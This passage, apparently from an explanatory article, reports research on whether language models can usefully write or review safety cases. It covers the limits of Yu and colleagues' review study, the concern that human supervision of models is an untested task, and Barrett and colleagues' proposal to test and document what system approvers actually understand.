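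Yu and colleagues had no agreed list of the errors in each case, so they couldn't count how many the models missed or how many of the models' criticisms were mistaken. One of the researchers rated all the reviews for usefulness, informativeness and invented content, after agreeing on guidelines with a colleague. The results show that models can write reviews an expert finds helpful, but not that a case is safer after a model has approved it. Yu and colleagues say human reviewers are still necessary.

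Relying on a human reviewer is also a problem because, as Graydon and Lehman point out, supervising a model is a different task from writing an argument, and nobody knows how well people do it. They consider thinking the hard part of a safety case, so automating the typing may save little effort and may also tempt people to think less.

Barrett and colleagues share this worry. A good safety case used to be evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system, but a model can now produce a coherent case that nobody understands. They propose that the person who approves a system should sign a statement of what they understand and what they don't, supported by tests of whether they can explain, reason about, predict, challenge and revise the argument. For the pump, one test question might be what happens to G1 if a battery change erases the guard's record. Barrett and colleagues tried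 the method on two scenarios, one of them a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They were able to apply it, and it led them to change the design as well as the argument. They devised tests for the decision-makers but haven't yet tried them on anyone.
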